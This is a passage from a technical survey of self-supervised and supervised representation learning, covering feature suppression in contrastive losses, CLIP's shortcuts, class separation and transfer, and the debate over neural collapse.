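Ouattara and colleagues then froze the encoders and trained classifiers on 10% of the labels for 12 weather attributes. The style encoder reached an average F1 of 0.971, against 0.915 for MoCo v3 and 0.885 for ST-STORM's own content encoder. The content encoder had lost weather information, as intended, and the style encoder had kept it. In a smaller experiment, removing step 5 lowered the style encoder's score from 0.934 to 0.879. On melanoma detection, the style encoder scored 0.943 against 0.926 for MoCo v3, a narrow lead on 1000 test images.

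The separation did not harm object recognition. With all the ImageNet labels, the content encoder was 75.4% accurate and MoCo v3 was 73.8% accurate. Combining style and content raised accuracy to 78.4%, but some of the gain may come from size, because the combination uses two encoders with about 44 million weights between them. With only 1% of the labels, the combination was slightly less accurate than content alone.

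Training is much more complex than for AugSelf. The loss has eight terms, and the full system has about 162 million weights, although each encoder kept after training has only 20 to 24 million. Ouattara and colleagues did not remove the adversarial part in their ablations, so it is unclear whether a simpler way of altering appearance would work as well. The division into content and style also depends on the task. Darkness, for example, changes a scene's appearance but also hides objects, so no fixed boundary assigns that change to only one of the two encoders.

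## Features that contrastive training ignores although both views share them

In feature suppression, an easier feature keeps a network from learning another feature that augmentation leaves intact and that would also help to match the two views. This is more puzzling than when a network drops a feature that differs between the views, since such a feature doesn't help to match them.

### A tag that solves the matching task

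Suppose every photograph in a batch of 256 carries a random 12-bit tag, such as a faint pattern in one corner, that augmentation never alters. With 4096 possible tags, about 94% of the photographs have a tag that appears nowhere else in the batch. For simplicity, assume InfoNCE compares each first view with only the 256 second views.

A network that has learned nothing gives every candidate an equal share, and its loss is ln 256, or 5.5. Now suppose it learns to read the tag and nothing else, and puts the codes of different tags at right angles. The partner has similarity 1 and, if the tag is not repeated, every other candidate has similarity 0. At $\tau = 0.1$ the loss is

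$$\ln\left(1 + 255\,e^{-10}\right) \approx 0.01$$

The gradient shrinks too. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, show that the loss pulls the partner's code with a force of $(1-p)/\tau$, where $p$ is the partner's share. Learning the tag raises $p$ from 0.004 to 0.989, which cuts the force to about 1/87 of its starting value. Little remains to drive learning about the object. (A head with 128 outputs cannot put 4096 codes at exact right angles, but random directions come close enough to give a loss of about 0.017.)

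Recognising the object still helps with the 6% of photographs whose tags are repeated. When two photographs share a tag, each has a loss of about 0.7, which the network could remove by recognising what they show. This would reduce the average loss over the batch by only about 0.04.

Ranking features by stability leads to the same result. The tag never changes between views, so every function of it has a stability of 1. A 12-bit tag has 4095 uncorrelated non-constant functions, enough to fill all 2048 dimensions of a ResNet-50 before any object feature that augmentation changes even slightly is included.

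### Experiments with competing features

Chen, Luo and Li (2021) created almost exactly this situation in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*. They gave each image extra channels holding random bits, with the same value at every pixel, and augmented only the ordinary colour channels. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a few bits ruined the linear-probe accuracy of contrastive training. The 2020 preprint adds that on CIFAR-10 the network ignored the photographs completely with fewer than 15 bits.

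Changing the contrastive loss, the batch size or the store of negatives did not prevent this. Lowering the temperature helped slightly but reduced accuracy when there were no extra bits. Larger batches are impractical because each extra bit doubles the batch size required, so a 30-bit tag would need a batch of more than a billion images. BYOL also showed suppression in a preliminary test, so the problem is not specific to losses with negatives.

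The extra bits barely affected a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a code, because reading the tag does not help it reproduce the rest of the image. Adding a reconstruction loss, as Wang and colleagues did, is therefore a natural remedy, but *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) considers it too computationally demanding at the scale of CLIP. A shortcut does not need its own channels, either. In *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026), a visible watermark in the corner of each CIFAR-10 image made SimCLR's loss fall quickly to zero.

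Chen, Luo and Li also laid handwritten digits over ImageNet photographs. Unlike Tamkin and colleagues, who varied how often an overlay disappeared, they always kept the overlay and varied the number of different digit images, up to 60,000. As this number grew, the overlay became more useful for telling photographs apart, and linear probes got better at recognising the digits and much worse at recognising the objects. The number of digit images had little effect on a network trained with ImageNet labels.

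In a third experiment, each training image contained two digits. One was always 20 pixels wide, while the other ranged from 20 to 80. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on the digit of fixed size.

| Training | Other digit 20 pixels | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, $\tau = 0.05$ | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
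| SimCLR, $\tau = 0.2$ | 98.7% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| No training | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

SimCLR recognised the other digit with at least 97% accuracy throughout. Random crops sometimes cut the small digit out of a view, but they did so in every column, so cropping alone cannot explain the decline. The presence of several objects alone cannot explain it either, because SimCLR's accuracy was still between 96% and 99% when each training image contained 16 digits of equal size.

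### A low loss does not rule out suppression

Longer training may not fix these failures. Robinson and colleagues prove that an encoder can reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss and still suppress features. They treat an image as a combination of independent features, such as colour and shape. An encoder suppresses a feature if the distribution of the encoder's codes does not depend on the feature's value. For example, an encoder that records only shape suppresses colour. An encoder distinguishes a feature if images with different values of that feature never share a code.

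With an unlimited number of negatives, the InfoNCE loss again splits into a term for partners and a term for negatives. The first is lowest when partners have identical codes, and the second when codes spread evenly over the sphere of unit vectors. The proof assumes that every feature is a point on that sphere, evenly distributed across images and unchanged by augmentation. Under these assumptions, an encoder that outputs only the colour minimises both terms, and so does one that outputs only the shape. Both encoders therefore have the same loss, although the first suppresses shape and the second suppresses colour.

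The assumption is strong because it requires every feature to have enough detail to identify an image on its own. A 12-bit tag roughly meets this requirement in a batch of 256, but a cat's colour falls far short if it can only be ginger or grey. The theorem also shows only that suppressing solutions exist, not whether training finds them.

Robinson and colleagues trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of artificial images with ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Encoders with lower loss tended to make fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Similarly, among seven encoders trained on photographs with overlaid digits, lower loss accompanied better digit recognition and worse object recognition. These are correlations across training settings, but they show that a lower loss is an unreliable sign of a better encoder.

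### Harder negatives and altered codes

A network that matches photographs by colour has trouble only when several candidates have similar colours. Giving more weight to such candidates should force it to learn other features. Robinson and colleagues did this in two ways, by lowering the temperature and by sampling negatives that the encoder already represented as similar to the image being matched. On Trifeature, both methods improved how well the encoder represented shape and texture but worsened how well it represented colour.

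They also prove a result that helps to explain the trade-off. If every image in a batch has the same colour, colour cannot help to identify an image's partner. The best encoder then spreads the images of each colour evenly over the whole sphere, so the colour can no longer be recovered from the codes. Concentrating on hard negatives moves training towards this extreme. The trade-off is sometimes small. In the experiment with two digits, a lower temperature greatly improved recognition of the smaller digit and reduced recognition of the larger one by only about a percentage point.

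Robinson and colleagues' own remedy, implicit feature modification (IFM), makes matching harder without choosing different images. It shifts the codes in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For a view with code $v$, the partner's code moves away from $v$ by a distance $\varepsilon$, and each negative's code moves towards it by $\varepsilon$. This lowers the partner's similarity by $\varepsilon$ and raises every negative's by the same amount:

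$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log\frac{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{(s_i^-+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one. In effect, IFM requires a wider margin between the partner and the negatives. In the tag example, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.08 and makes the pull on the partner about seven times as strong. That is still a thirteenth of the pull at the start of training, so IFM reduces the shortcut's advantage but does not remove it.

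On Trifeature, IFM improved the representation of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. The gains on photographs were small, with linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet100 rising from 80.4% with MoCo v2 to between 80.7% and 81.1%, depending on $\varepsilon$. On medical images from COPDGene, a study of chronic lung disease, the $R^2$ for one measure of lung function rose from 0.566 to 0.615, while most other outcomes changed little. On the standard image datasets, the altered loss did about as well as the ordinary loss, and combining the two did better than using either alone.

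### Subclasses that a network learns and then unlearns

Training with labels can also suppress features. Supervised contrastive learning treats any two images of the same class as a positive pair, which favours class collapse. Ordinary classification losses also draw the representations of each class closer together. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) analyses class collapse and feature suppression in one simplified model.

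Each image in the model is a sum of four parts: a class feature (cat or dog), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), one irrelevant feature such as a grass or forest background, and noise. Augmentation replaces only the noise. The encoder $f$ is linear, and the loss is

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

The first term rewards similar codes for positive pairs, and the second penalises any overlap between the codes of randomly chosen images. The positive $x^+$ is any image of the same class in the supervised version, and another copy of the same image in the unsupervised version.

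Minimizing the supervised contrastive loss gives all training images of a class the same representation. Xue and colleagues prove that new images of the class need not share one representation. For example, an encoder can respond to fluffiness in cats but use the noise particular to each training image to cancel that response. New images have different noise, so the cancellation fails, and a linear classifier can tell fluffy cats from other cats almost perfectly.

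This solution needs very large weights. With 5000 training views and noise of size one, the cancelling weights are about 70 times as large as the weight on fluffiness. Among the encoders with the lowest loss, the one with the smallest weights ignores fluffiness, so the subclasses collapse on new images too. Low supervised loss therefore implies collapse if the weights are also as small as possible, but not by itself.

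Which solution training reaches depends on gradient descent, whose steps in this model are

$$W_{t+1} = W_t + 4\eta\left(W_t M^+ - W_t M W_t^\top W_t M\right)$$

where $W$ contains the encoder's weights, $\eta$ sets the size of the steps, $M^+$ describes the average image of each class and $M$ describes all the training images. The weights start small, so the second term, which multiplies three copies of them, hardly matters at first. The first term amplifies the strongest direction among the class averages. If animals are somewhat fluffy on average, that direction includes fluffiness, and the encoder learns to detect it although the labels say nothing about it. Xue and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the average is large enough compared with the class feature.

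As the weights grow, the second term becomes as large as the first. It counteracts each feature according to that feature's strength across all the images, and fluffiness is stronger across all the images than among the class averages. The encoder therefore unlearns fluffiness but keeps the difference between cats and dogs. In a simulation, the response to fluffiness peaked almost exactly when the two terms became equal in size. It has not been proved that unlearning must occur.

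They did observe it in a real network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with labels for 20 broad classes and tested with linear probes on the 100 finer ones. Accuracy on the finer classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the broad classes did not drop. Some of the finer classes reached about 80% before declining, and the average after full training was 26.1%. An earlier checkpoint would have been a better encoder for a task that depends on the finer distinctions.

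### When a wider encoder helps

In the unsupervised version of the model, positive pairs agree perfectly on class, fluffiness and background. These features are therefore equally stable, and an encoder with enough outputs keeps them all. With fewer outputs, many different selections of features reach the same minimum loss. Xue and colleagues prove that the selection with the smallest weights contains the features that vary most from image to image, since a feature with a wide range needs only a small weight. If background varies more than the feature that separates cats from dogs, an encoder with too few outputs can keep the background and drop the class. Gradient descent did this in their simulations.

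A second theorem covers irrelevant features like the 12-bit tag. It assumes that every image has its own irrelevant feature, and that augmentation preserves this feature but slightly disturbs the class feature. The solution with the smallest weights then ignores the class at any width.

One experiment tested the effect of width by adding two random bits to CIFAR-10 images and one to CIFAR-100 images, then varying the number of filters in a ResNet-18. Making every layer 32 times as wide raised linear-probe accuracy on the finer labels from 34.4% to 76.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 11.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, widening only the last block 16-fold gave 58.1%, while widening every layer 16-fold gave 72.0%. These two networks have the same output width, so part of the gain must come from the wider earlier layers.

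On MNIST with 15 random bits, widening the network did not stop contrastive training from ignoring image features. This may be because 15 bits have 32,767 uncorrelated functions besides the constant, too many for the encoder to represent along with the image. Two bits have only three such functions, so a moderately wide encoder has room for them and for the image.

### Why mixing the two losses can avoid both failures

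Xue and colleagues also study a weighted sum:

$$L_{\mathrm{joint}} = \beta L_{\mathrm{supervised}} + (1-\beta) L_{\mathrm{unsupervised}}$$

The two losses differ only in their positive pairs. Minimising their sum is therefore the same as ordinary contrastive training in which a share $\beta$ of the positive pairs contain two images of one class and the rest contain two copies of one image. This mix of pairs changes the stability of each feature.

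| Feature | Supervised pairs | Unsupervised pairs | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fluffy or not | 0 | 1 | $1-\beta$ |
| Background | 0 | 1 | $1-\beta$ |

Supervised pairs don't reward the encoder for keeping fluffiness, and unsupervised pairs don't favor the class over the background. When training mixes the two, the class takes priority, and fluffiness and the background compete for the remaining capacity. Xue and colleagues prove that the solution with the smallest weights then keeps both class and fluffiness, provided that the encoder has enough capacity and fluffiness varies enough compared with the irrelevant features. Fluffiness is preserved when pairs disagree on it only some of the time. Tamkin and colleagues similarly preserved a feature by hiding it in only some views.

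The table gives linear-probe accuracies for real networks, with $\beta = 0.5$ on MNIST and 0.8 elsewhere.

| Training data | Test labels | Supervised | Unsupervised | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 finer classes | 26.1% | – | 41.4% |
| MNIST with random bits | Digits | – | 61.2% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-100 with a random bit | 100 finer classes | 28.1% | 34.1% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-100 with a random bit | 20 broad classes | 61.1% | 52.3% | 63.9% |

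The mixture was the most accurate in every comparison, but it beat unsupervised training by only 1.6 points on the finer classes with a random bit.

The model differs greatly from these networks. Its features are independent, lie at right angles and add up, so none is harder to compute than another. A real ResNet can detect a tag in its first layer but needs many layers to recognise a dog. The model also has no projection head, and its proofs require the number of input dimensions to exceed the square of the number of training views. A CIFAR image has 3072 dimensions, while the square of the number of training images, 50,000, is 2.5 billion. The theorems about collapse and suppression describe the solution with the smallest weights. Researchers have not settled whether gradient descent tends towards that solution in problems of this kind, and some argue that it tends towards weight matrices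 of low rank instead. The experiments support the model's qualitative predictions, but not its exact conditions.

### Tests on large image-text encoders

The clearest recent evidence of suppression in large encoders comes from the text side of CLIP. Long captions usually begin with a one-sentence summary of the picture, followed by details. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) argues that this summary is a shortcut, because a network that can match images to summaries gains little from using the rest of the caption. The paper tested Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned on long captions, and found that its image codes were slightly more similar on average to the summary alone (0.320) than to the full caption (0.308). Adding correct details therefore made the match worse.

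Removing the first sentence from test captions lowered Long-CLIP's accuracy at finding the right image by 17.1 points. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since the sentence contains useful information. Moving the sentence to fourth place still lowered accuracy by 9.7 points, even though it removed no information.

Changing the training captions gives stronger evidence. Long-CLIP trains on each full caption and also on its first sentence alone. Lavoie and colleagues replaced that sentence with the rest of the caption. With the same amount of training, accuracy at finding images from long captions rose from 82.7% to 92.6% on one benchmark and from 75.2% to 80.9% on another. Accuracy with short captions also rose, from 40.6% to 42.2% on the COCO photographs. Their full method also improved encoders based on OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2. These experiments used fine-tuning rather than pretraining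 from scratch, but they show that a shared shortcut can hold back learning even in encoders already trained on web-scale data.

On the image side, the evidence points more to trouble reading features out than to a failure to learn them. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 CLIP-type models on choosing the right description from four for photographs of two objects, such as a pot and a chair. Accuracy was 17.5 to 56 points lower when one object was off-centre. In the models examined more closely, the parts of the network that represent individual image patches still responded to the off-centre object, but the information disappeared when the last layer combined the patches into one code. Drawing red boxes around the objects, without retraining, raised one model's off-centre accuracy from 33.5% to 73.5% but lowered another's by 10.1 points. The study did not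 test whether the contrastive loss causes the information to disappear. The models may have learned to favour the centre because photographers put their subjects there.

*Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) finds that CLIP can respond so strongly to a plane or bus that it barely responds to a person in the same picture. According to *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025), an image's embedding moves further from the label of each object as the number of objects grows. Beyond six to eight objects, random noise is about as close to those labels as the image is. But low similarity does not prove that the embedding leaves the objects out. An equal blend of eight orthogonal object directions would contain all eight, yet its cosine similarity to each would be only 0.35.

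Linear probes test this more directly. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), probes on CLIP's image codes identified the attributes of particular objects in computer-generated scenes. Their accuracy was about 0.9 for scenes with two objects and 0.6 for scenes with many, still well above chance. An earlier study, *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (2024), found that probes recognised objects almost perfectly if a caption mentioned them and with 0.87 accuracy if it did not. In both studies, the features seem partially weakened rather than almost completely suppressed, as the small digit was in SimCLR.

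Text within an image resembles the artificial tag more closely. CLIP may classify a cat as a goose if "Goose" is written across the photograph. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) finds that the encoder represents both the object and the word, in largely separate components, and that disentangling them restores recognition of the object. The network has still learned what a cat looks like, even when the word determines the classification.

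Shortcuts can also harm a network that has already learned the useful features. Many chest X-rays show the same findings, so their reports are interchangeable, but CLIP's loss trains the model to match each image only with its own report. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) argues that once the encoders have learned the findings, they can lower the loss further only by using incidental details, such as a report's wording or a marker at the edge of the image. The embeddings of images with the same finding then move apart, and short prompts that name the finding no longer match them well.

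## How class labels and tighter classes reduce transfer

Training on class labels requires more invariance than any augmentation does. A random tint changes only a cat's colour, but a class can contain a ginger kitten asleep on a sofa and a grey cat on a fence, and the network is trained to ignore every difference between the two photographs. A network that ignored all differences within a class would give every image in that class the same code. For the 1000 ImageNet classes, the code could then take only 1000 values, so it could carry at most about 10 bits about an image, whereas telling all 1.28 million training images apart takes about 20 bits.

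An experiment by Kornblith and colleagues shows how little those 10 bits would help on other datasets. They took a network trained on ImageNet labels, kept only its predicted class for each image, and matched each ImageNet class to a class in a new dataset to classify as many images correctly as possible. A fully collapsed network that made the same predictions could do only about as well as this matching.

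| New task | Its classes that are also in ImageNet | Accuracy from the predicted class alone | Linear probe on all the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | 0 of 196 | 4.0% | 60.3% |
| Flowers | 1 of 102 | 7.6% | 94.0% |
| Food | 7 of 101 | 15.4% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 of 10 | 65.1% | 92.4% |
| Pet breeds | 25 of 37 | 71.2% | 92.0% |

The actual features did far better, so ordinary training on labels preserves much of the detail within each class. The amount preserved depends heavily on the loss.

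### Nine ways to train on the same labels

Kornblith and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine losses, eight networks for each. The baseline was softmax cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which turns the scores for the 1000 classes into probabilities and rewards a high probability for the right one. Five of the alternatives modify it:

- Label smoothing moves about a tenth of the target probability from the right class to all classes equally.
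- Dropout randomly switches off features just before the last layer.
- An extra weight penalty keeps the last layer's weights small.
- A logit penalty keeps the class scores themselves small.
- Logit normalisation rescales the scores to a fixed overall length.

Cosine softmax scores each class by the angle between the image's features and a direction learned for that class. Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no prediction. Squared error trains the correct class's score towards a fixed positive number and the other scores towards zero.

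To measure how tightly each network packed its classes, the researchers used the cosine distance between features, which is one minus their cosine similarity. Class separation compares the average distance within classes to the average distance overall:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

Suppose the features have only two dimensions, and fluffy and smooth cats lie 30° on either side of a "cat" direction. Fluffy and smooth dogs lie 30° on either side of a "dog" direction, at right angles to the first. The average distance is 0.25 within classes and 0.625 overall, so the class separation is 0.60. If the 30° angles shrink to 10°, the class separation rises to 0.94, and fluffy and smooth cats are only 20° apart instead of 60°. A linear classifier can still separate them but needs more labels, as with the shrunken features in Shi and colleagues' model. The difference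 between fluffy and smooth disappears only when the class separation reaches 1.

The table orders the losses by class separation, measured on the ImageNet training images just before the last layer. The other columns show accuracies.

| Loss | Class separation | ImageNet | Cars, linear probe | Pets, linear probe | Cars, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.349 | 77.0% | 60.3% | 92.0% | 91.3% |
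| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 77.6% | 54.8% | 92.9% | 91.2% |
| Sigmoid | 0.427 | 77.9% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 91.8% |
| Dropout | 0.461 | 77.5% | 54.7% | 92.6% | 91.2% |
| Logit normalisation | 0.517 | 77.8% | 45.4% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| Extra weight penalty | 0.572 | 77.7% | 50.3% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Logit penalty | 0.601 | 77.7% | 48.3% | 92.3% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 77.9% | 36.7% | 91.1% | 91.3% |
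| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2% | 15.3% | 84.7% | 91.4% |

All the alternatives except squared error beat softmax on ImageNet by a statistically significant margin of less than one percentage point. On car models, linear probes were between 4 and 45 points less accurate with the alternatives than with softmax. Across the nine losses, greater class separation went with lower average accuracy on eight transfer datasets (rank correlation −0.93). The losses ranked in much the same order with nearest-neighbour classifiers and with Inception v3, a different network design. Softmax features also did best on chest X-rays, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs.

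The form of squared error suggests why it packs classes so tightly. Softmax cross-entropy is close to zero once the correct class's score is well above the others, so two cat images can both have low loss with quite different scores. Squared error gives every cat image the same 1000 target scores. Images that match these targets can differ only in directions that the last layer ignores, and the measured class separation of 0.845 indicates that they vary little even in those directions.

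After fine-tuning, the differences on car models almost vanish, because fine-tuning rewrites the last layers, where the networks differ most. But a difference remained on SUN397, a collection of photographs of 397 kinds of scene, where fine-tuned accuracy was 63.4% after pretraining with softmax and 56.9% after cosine softmax.

### Changing the temperature of one loss

The nine losses differ in many ways besides class separation, so the correlation alone does not show that tighter classes cause worse transfer. A more controlled test used cosine softmax and varied only its temperature $\tau$, which divides each similarity as in InfoNCE.

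A higher temperature makes a low loss harder to reach. Suppose an image's similarity to its own class direction exceeds its similarity to each of the other 999 by 0.1. If we ignore the small offset learned for each class, the loss is 0.04 at $\tau = 0.01$, so further training does little to tighten the class. At $\tau = 0.08$ the loss is 5.7, not far below the 6.9 of random guessing, and the gap in similarity would have to grow to 0.8 to reduce the loss to 0.04.

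| Temperature | Class separation | ImageNet | Cars | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.236 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 93.6% | 91.7% |
| 0.03 | 0.475 | 77.5% | 51.8% | 87.4% | 92.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.634 | 77.6% | 38.6% | 78.3% | 91.0% |
| 0.08 | 0.770 | 77.6% | 25.7% | 63.2% | 89.3% |

At low temperatures, transfer trades off against ImageNet accuracy, since the best temperature for most transfer tasks lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.7 points. Raising the temperature from 0.05 to 0.08, however, left ImageNet accuracy unchanged while accuracy on cars fell by another 13 points. Tightening the classes beyond a certain point therefore did not help even on the training task.

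Higher accuracy on the training task does not require tighter classes. AutoAugment, a stronger mix of augmentations, raised the softmax network's ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.7%, while class separation barely changed, from 0.349 to 0.353.

### When the new task uses the old classes

Oxford Pets is the exception among the eight transfer datasets. Label smoothing beat softmax there by 0.9 points, and several other losses with moderately tight classes also did slightly better. Most of the breeds in Pets are ImageNet classes, so the within-class differences that training removed were mostly irrelevant to this task too. But the two losses with the tightest classes did worse than softmax on Pets. Overlap in class names is not enough for tighter classes to help. Nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes have counterparts in ImageNet, but softmax features still did best there, perhaps because the images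 are tiny and the classes much broader.

Kornblith and colleagues also tested transfer to the same classes used in training. They discarded each network's last layer and relearned the 1000 ImageNet classes from 40,000 images that the networks had not trained on. This reversed the ordering, with softmax features doing worst and features with greater class separation doing substantially better. Tighter classes also helped networks recognise the same classes in a different style. On sketches of ImageNet objects, cosine softmax was 24.8% accurate, compared with 21.8% for softmax. Kornblith and colleagues describe the tighter representations as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images.

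### How transfer changes during training

*Discriminability-Transferability Trade-Off* tracks the same tension during training, by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 labels and testing its features after every epoch. The features kept improving at separating the CIFAR-100 classes, as measured by whether each test image's nearest neighbour had the same label and by how well automatic clusters matched the labels. Transfer, measured by the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on the frozen features for STL-10 and CINIC-10, peaked in the middle of training and then fell. The same pattern appeared with four network designs and six target datasets.

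They attribute the fall in transfer accuracy to over-compression. They estimated that the features' information about the input fell during the later epochs, and that their information about the target datasets' labels rose and then fell along with transfer accuracy. But Goldfeld and colleagues showed that in a deterministic network, a falling estimate usually means only that the features are clustering more tightly. On this reading, over-compression means that the classes are tightening. It resembles the subclass unlearning that Xue and colleagues observed with a supervised contrastive loss.

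The late decline did not appear in *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning*, where transfer from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with softmax cross-entropy levelled off after about 80 epochs. In Kornblith and colleagues' softmax network, class separation on the training images peaked at epoch 32 and then declined. Dataset size may explain the difference. A ResNet-18 can fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100 almost perfectly and then spend many epochs tightening classes it already gets right, whereas the ImageNet network still misclassified 6% of its training images when training stopped.

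### Giving each image a reason to stay distinct

When class labels don't reward a network for distinguishing images of the same class, one remedy is to add a contrastive loss that does, as Xue and colleagues did. *Discriminability-Transferability Trade-Off* proposes contrastive temporal coding, which adds InfoNCE to the classification loss in two stages. In the first stage, the network has to match each image's features to a stored copy of that image's earlier features, with all other training images as the wrong candidates. The second stage continues training, and the network has to match each image's current features to those from a copy of the whole network saved at the end of the first stage.

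A collapsed network would do badly at this. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so if all the images in a class had the same code, the right candidate could get at most 1/500 of the probability and the loss could not fall below ln 500, about 6.2.

On CIFAR-100, contrastive temporal coding stopped the late decline in transfer and raised accuracy on the training task from 79.3% to 80.1%. With ImageNet pretraining, it modestly raised linear-probe accuracy, from 62.5% to 63.7% on bird species and from 27.8% to 28.2% on aircraft. AutoAugment alone did better, reaching 64.8% and 31.2%. After fine-tuning, contrastive temporal coding gained 1.6 points on both tasks. Differences in the frozen features alone don't easily explain these gains, because fine-tuning could have relearned the missing features.

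*A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning* tests a simpler combination on 12 datasets, including satellite images, medical images, sketches and handwritten characters. It compares softmax cross-entropy, supervised contrastive learning and ordinary contrastive learning, then adds the ordinary contrastive loss to each of the two supervised losses. In the table, the few-shot test uses five labelled images for each of five classes, and smaller networks pretrained on a subset of ImageNet. The last three columns are averages over the 12 datasets.

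| Pretraining loss | ImageNet | Few-shot | Fine-tuned on 1000 images | Fine-tuned on all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.6% | 60.0% | 69.8% | 88.1% |
| Contrastive | 66.1% | 61.2% | 70.8% | 88.4% |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.3% | 62.8% | 71.0% | 88.3% |
| Cross-entropy + contrastive | 77.5% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 88.4% |
| Supervised contrastive + contrastive | 77.1% | 63.5% | 71.3% | 88.6% |

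The last combination beat cross-entropy by 5.6 points with linear probes on the full datasets, and by 0.4 points after full fine-tuning. Training the cross-entropy model with the contrastive methods' augmentations raised its linear-probe average only from 75.7% to 75.9%, so stronger augmentation does not explain the gain.

Supervised contrastive learning pulls the members of a class together at least as directly as cross-entropy does, yet its features transferred better. However, its loss acts on the encoder through a projection head, while the cross-entropy loss acts through a single linear layer, so some of the tightening may have happened in the head instead of the encoder. Comparing cross-entropy with and without the added contrastive loss is cleaner, because the classification loss was attached to the encoder in the same way both times.

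When the researchers varied the weight of the contrastive loss relative to cross-entropy, ImageNet accuracy was highest at a weight of 1 and transfer was best at 2. Transfer gradually declined at higher weights, so more variation within classes is useful only up to a point.

### The dispute over neural collapse

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described how a classifier's features change when training continues after it gets every training image right. The features of each class cluster more tightly around their average, and the class averages move as far apart as possible, at equal distances from one another. They called this neural collapse and suggested that it improves generalisation. Researchers have since disagreed about whether it helps with new classes.

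Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that it does. They measure how blurred the boundary between two classes is by dividing the average variance within the classes by the squared distance between their averages:

$$V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_1 + \mathrm{Var}_2}{2\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2}$$

Their argument has three steps. If $V$ is small on the training images, it will also be small on new images of the same classes, provided that there are enough training images per class. Next, they treat whole classes as if they were data points. If the training classes are a random sample from some larger family of classes, $V$ should also be small for new classes from that family, and the possible gap shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of training classes. Finally, a small $V$ makes few-shot learning easy. With $k$ classes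 and $n$ labelled examples of each, a classifier that picks the nearest class average has an expected error of at most

$$16\,(k-1)\,V\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

For five classes with five examples each, the bound guarantees better accuracy than guessing only if $V$ is below about 0.01, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

The theorem's weak point is the step to new classes, where the bound depends on the smallest distance between the averages of any two classes in the family. The bound becomes useless if the network places two of these averages at the same point, and Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees they stay apart. A network that does not represent fluffiness puts fluffy and smooth cats at the same point, so the theorem does not help if those are the new classes.

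Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) base their objection on such a case in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. In their example, a network is trained only to tell animals from objects, using ten kinds of image, five in each group. If every new image lands on one of two points, a classifier on the frozen features can name only one kind correctly in each group, so its accuracy on all ten cannot exceed 20%.

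In real networks, Hui and colleagues found that collapse usually occurred on the training images but never on test images, whose within-class variance stayed well above zero. They therefore regard collapse as more a fact about optimisation than about generalisation. Their disagreement with Galanti and colleagues is partly over terminology. Hui and colleagues reserve "collapse" for variance that vanishes with a fixed amount of data, while Galanti and colleagues' guarantee tightens as data and classes are added.

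They also tested a partial version of the example. They trained a ResNet-18 to separate four kinds of animal from four kinds of vehicle in CIFAR-10, saved it at several stages of training, and fine-tuned each copy to recognise all eight kinds. The more collapsed the training features were, the lower the accuracy after fine-tuning. The same happened with a small network trained to separate odd from even digits. However, the more collapsed copies had also trained for longer, which may make a network harder to fine-tune for other reasons.

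### Which classes are tight

The two studies tested different relationships between training classes and new classes. Galanti and colleagues trained on up to 60 classes and tested on new classes of the same kind from the same dataset. Features that distinguish many known animals are likely to distinguish an unfamiliar one too. Hui and colleagues trained on two broad classes and then tested distinctions within them, which the original training had treated as noise.

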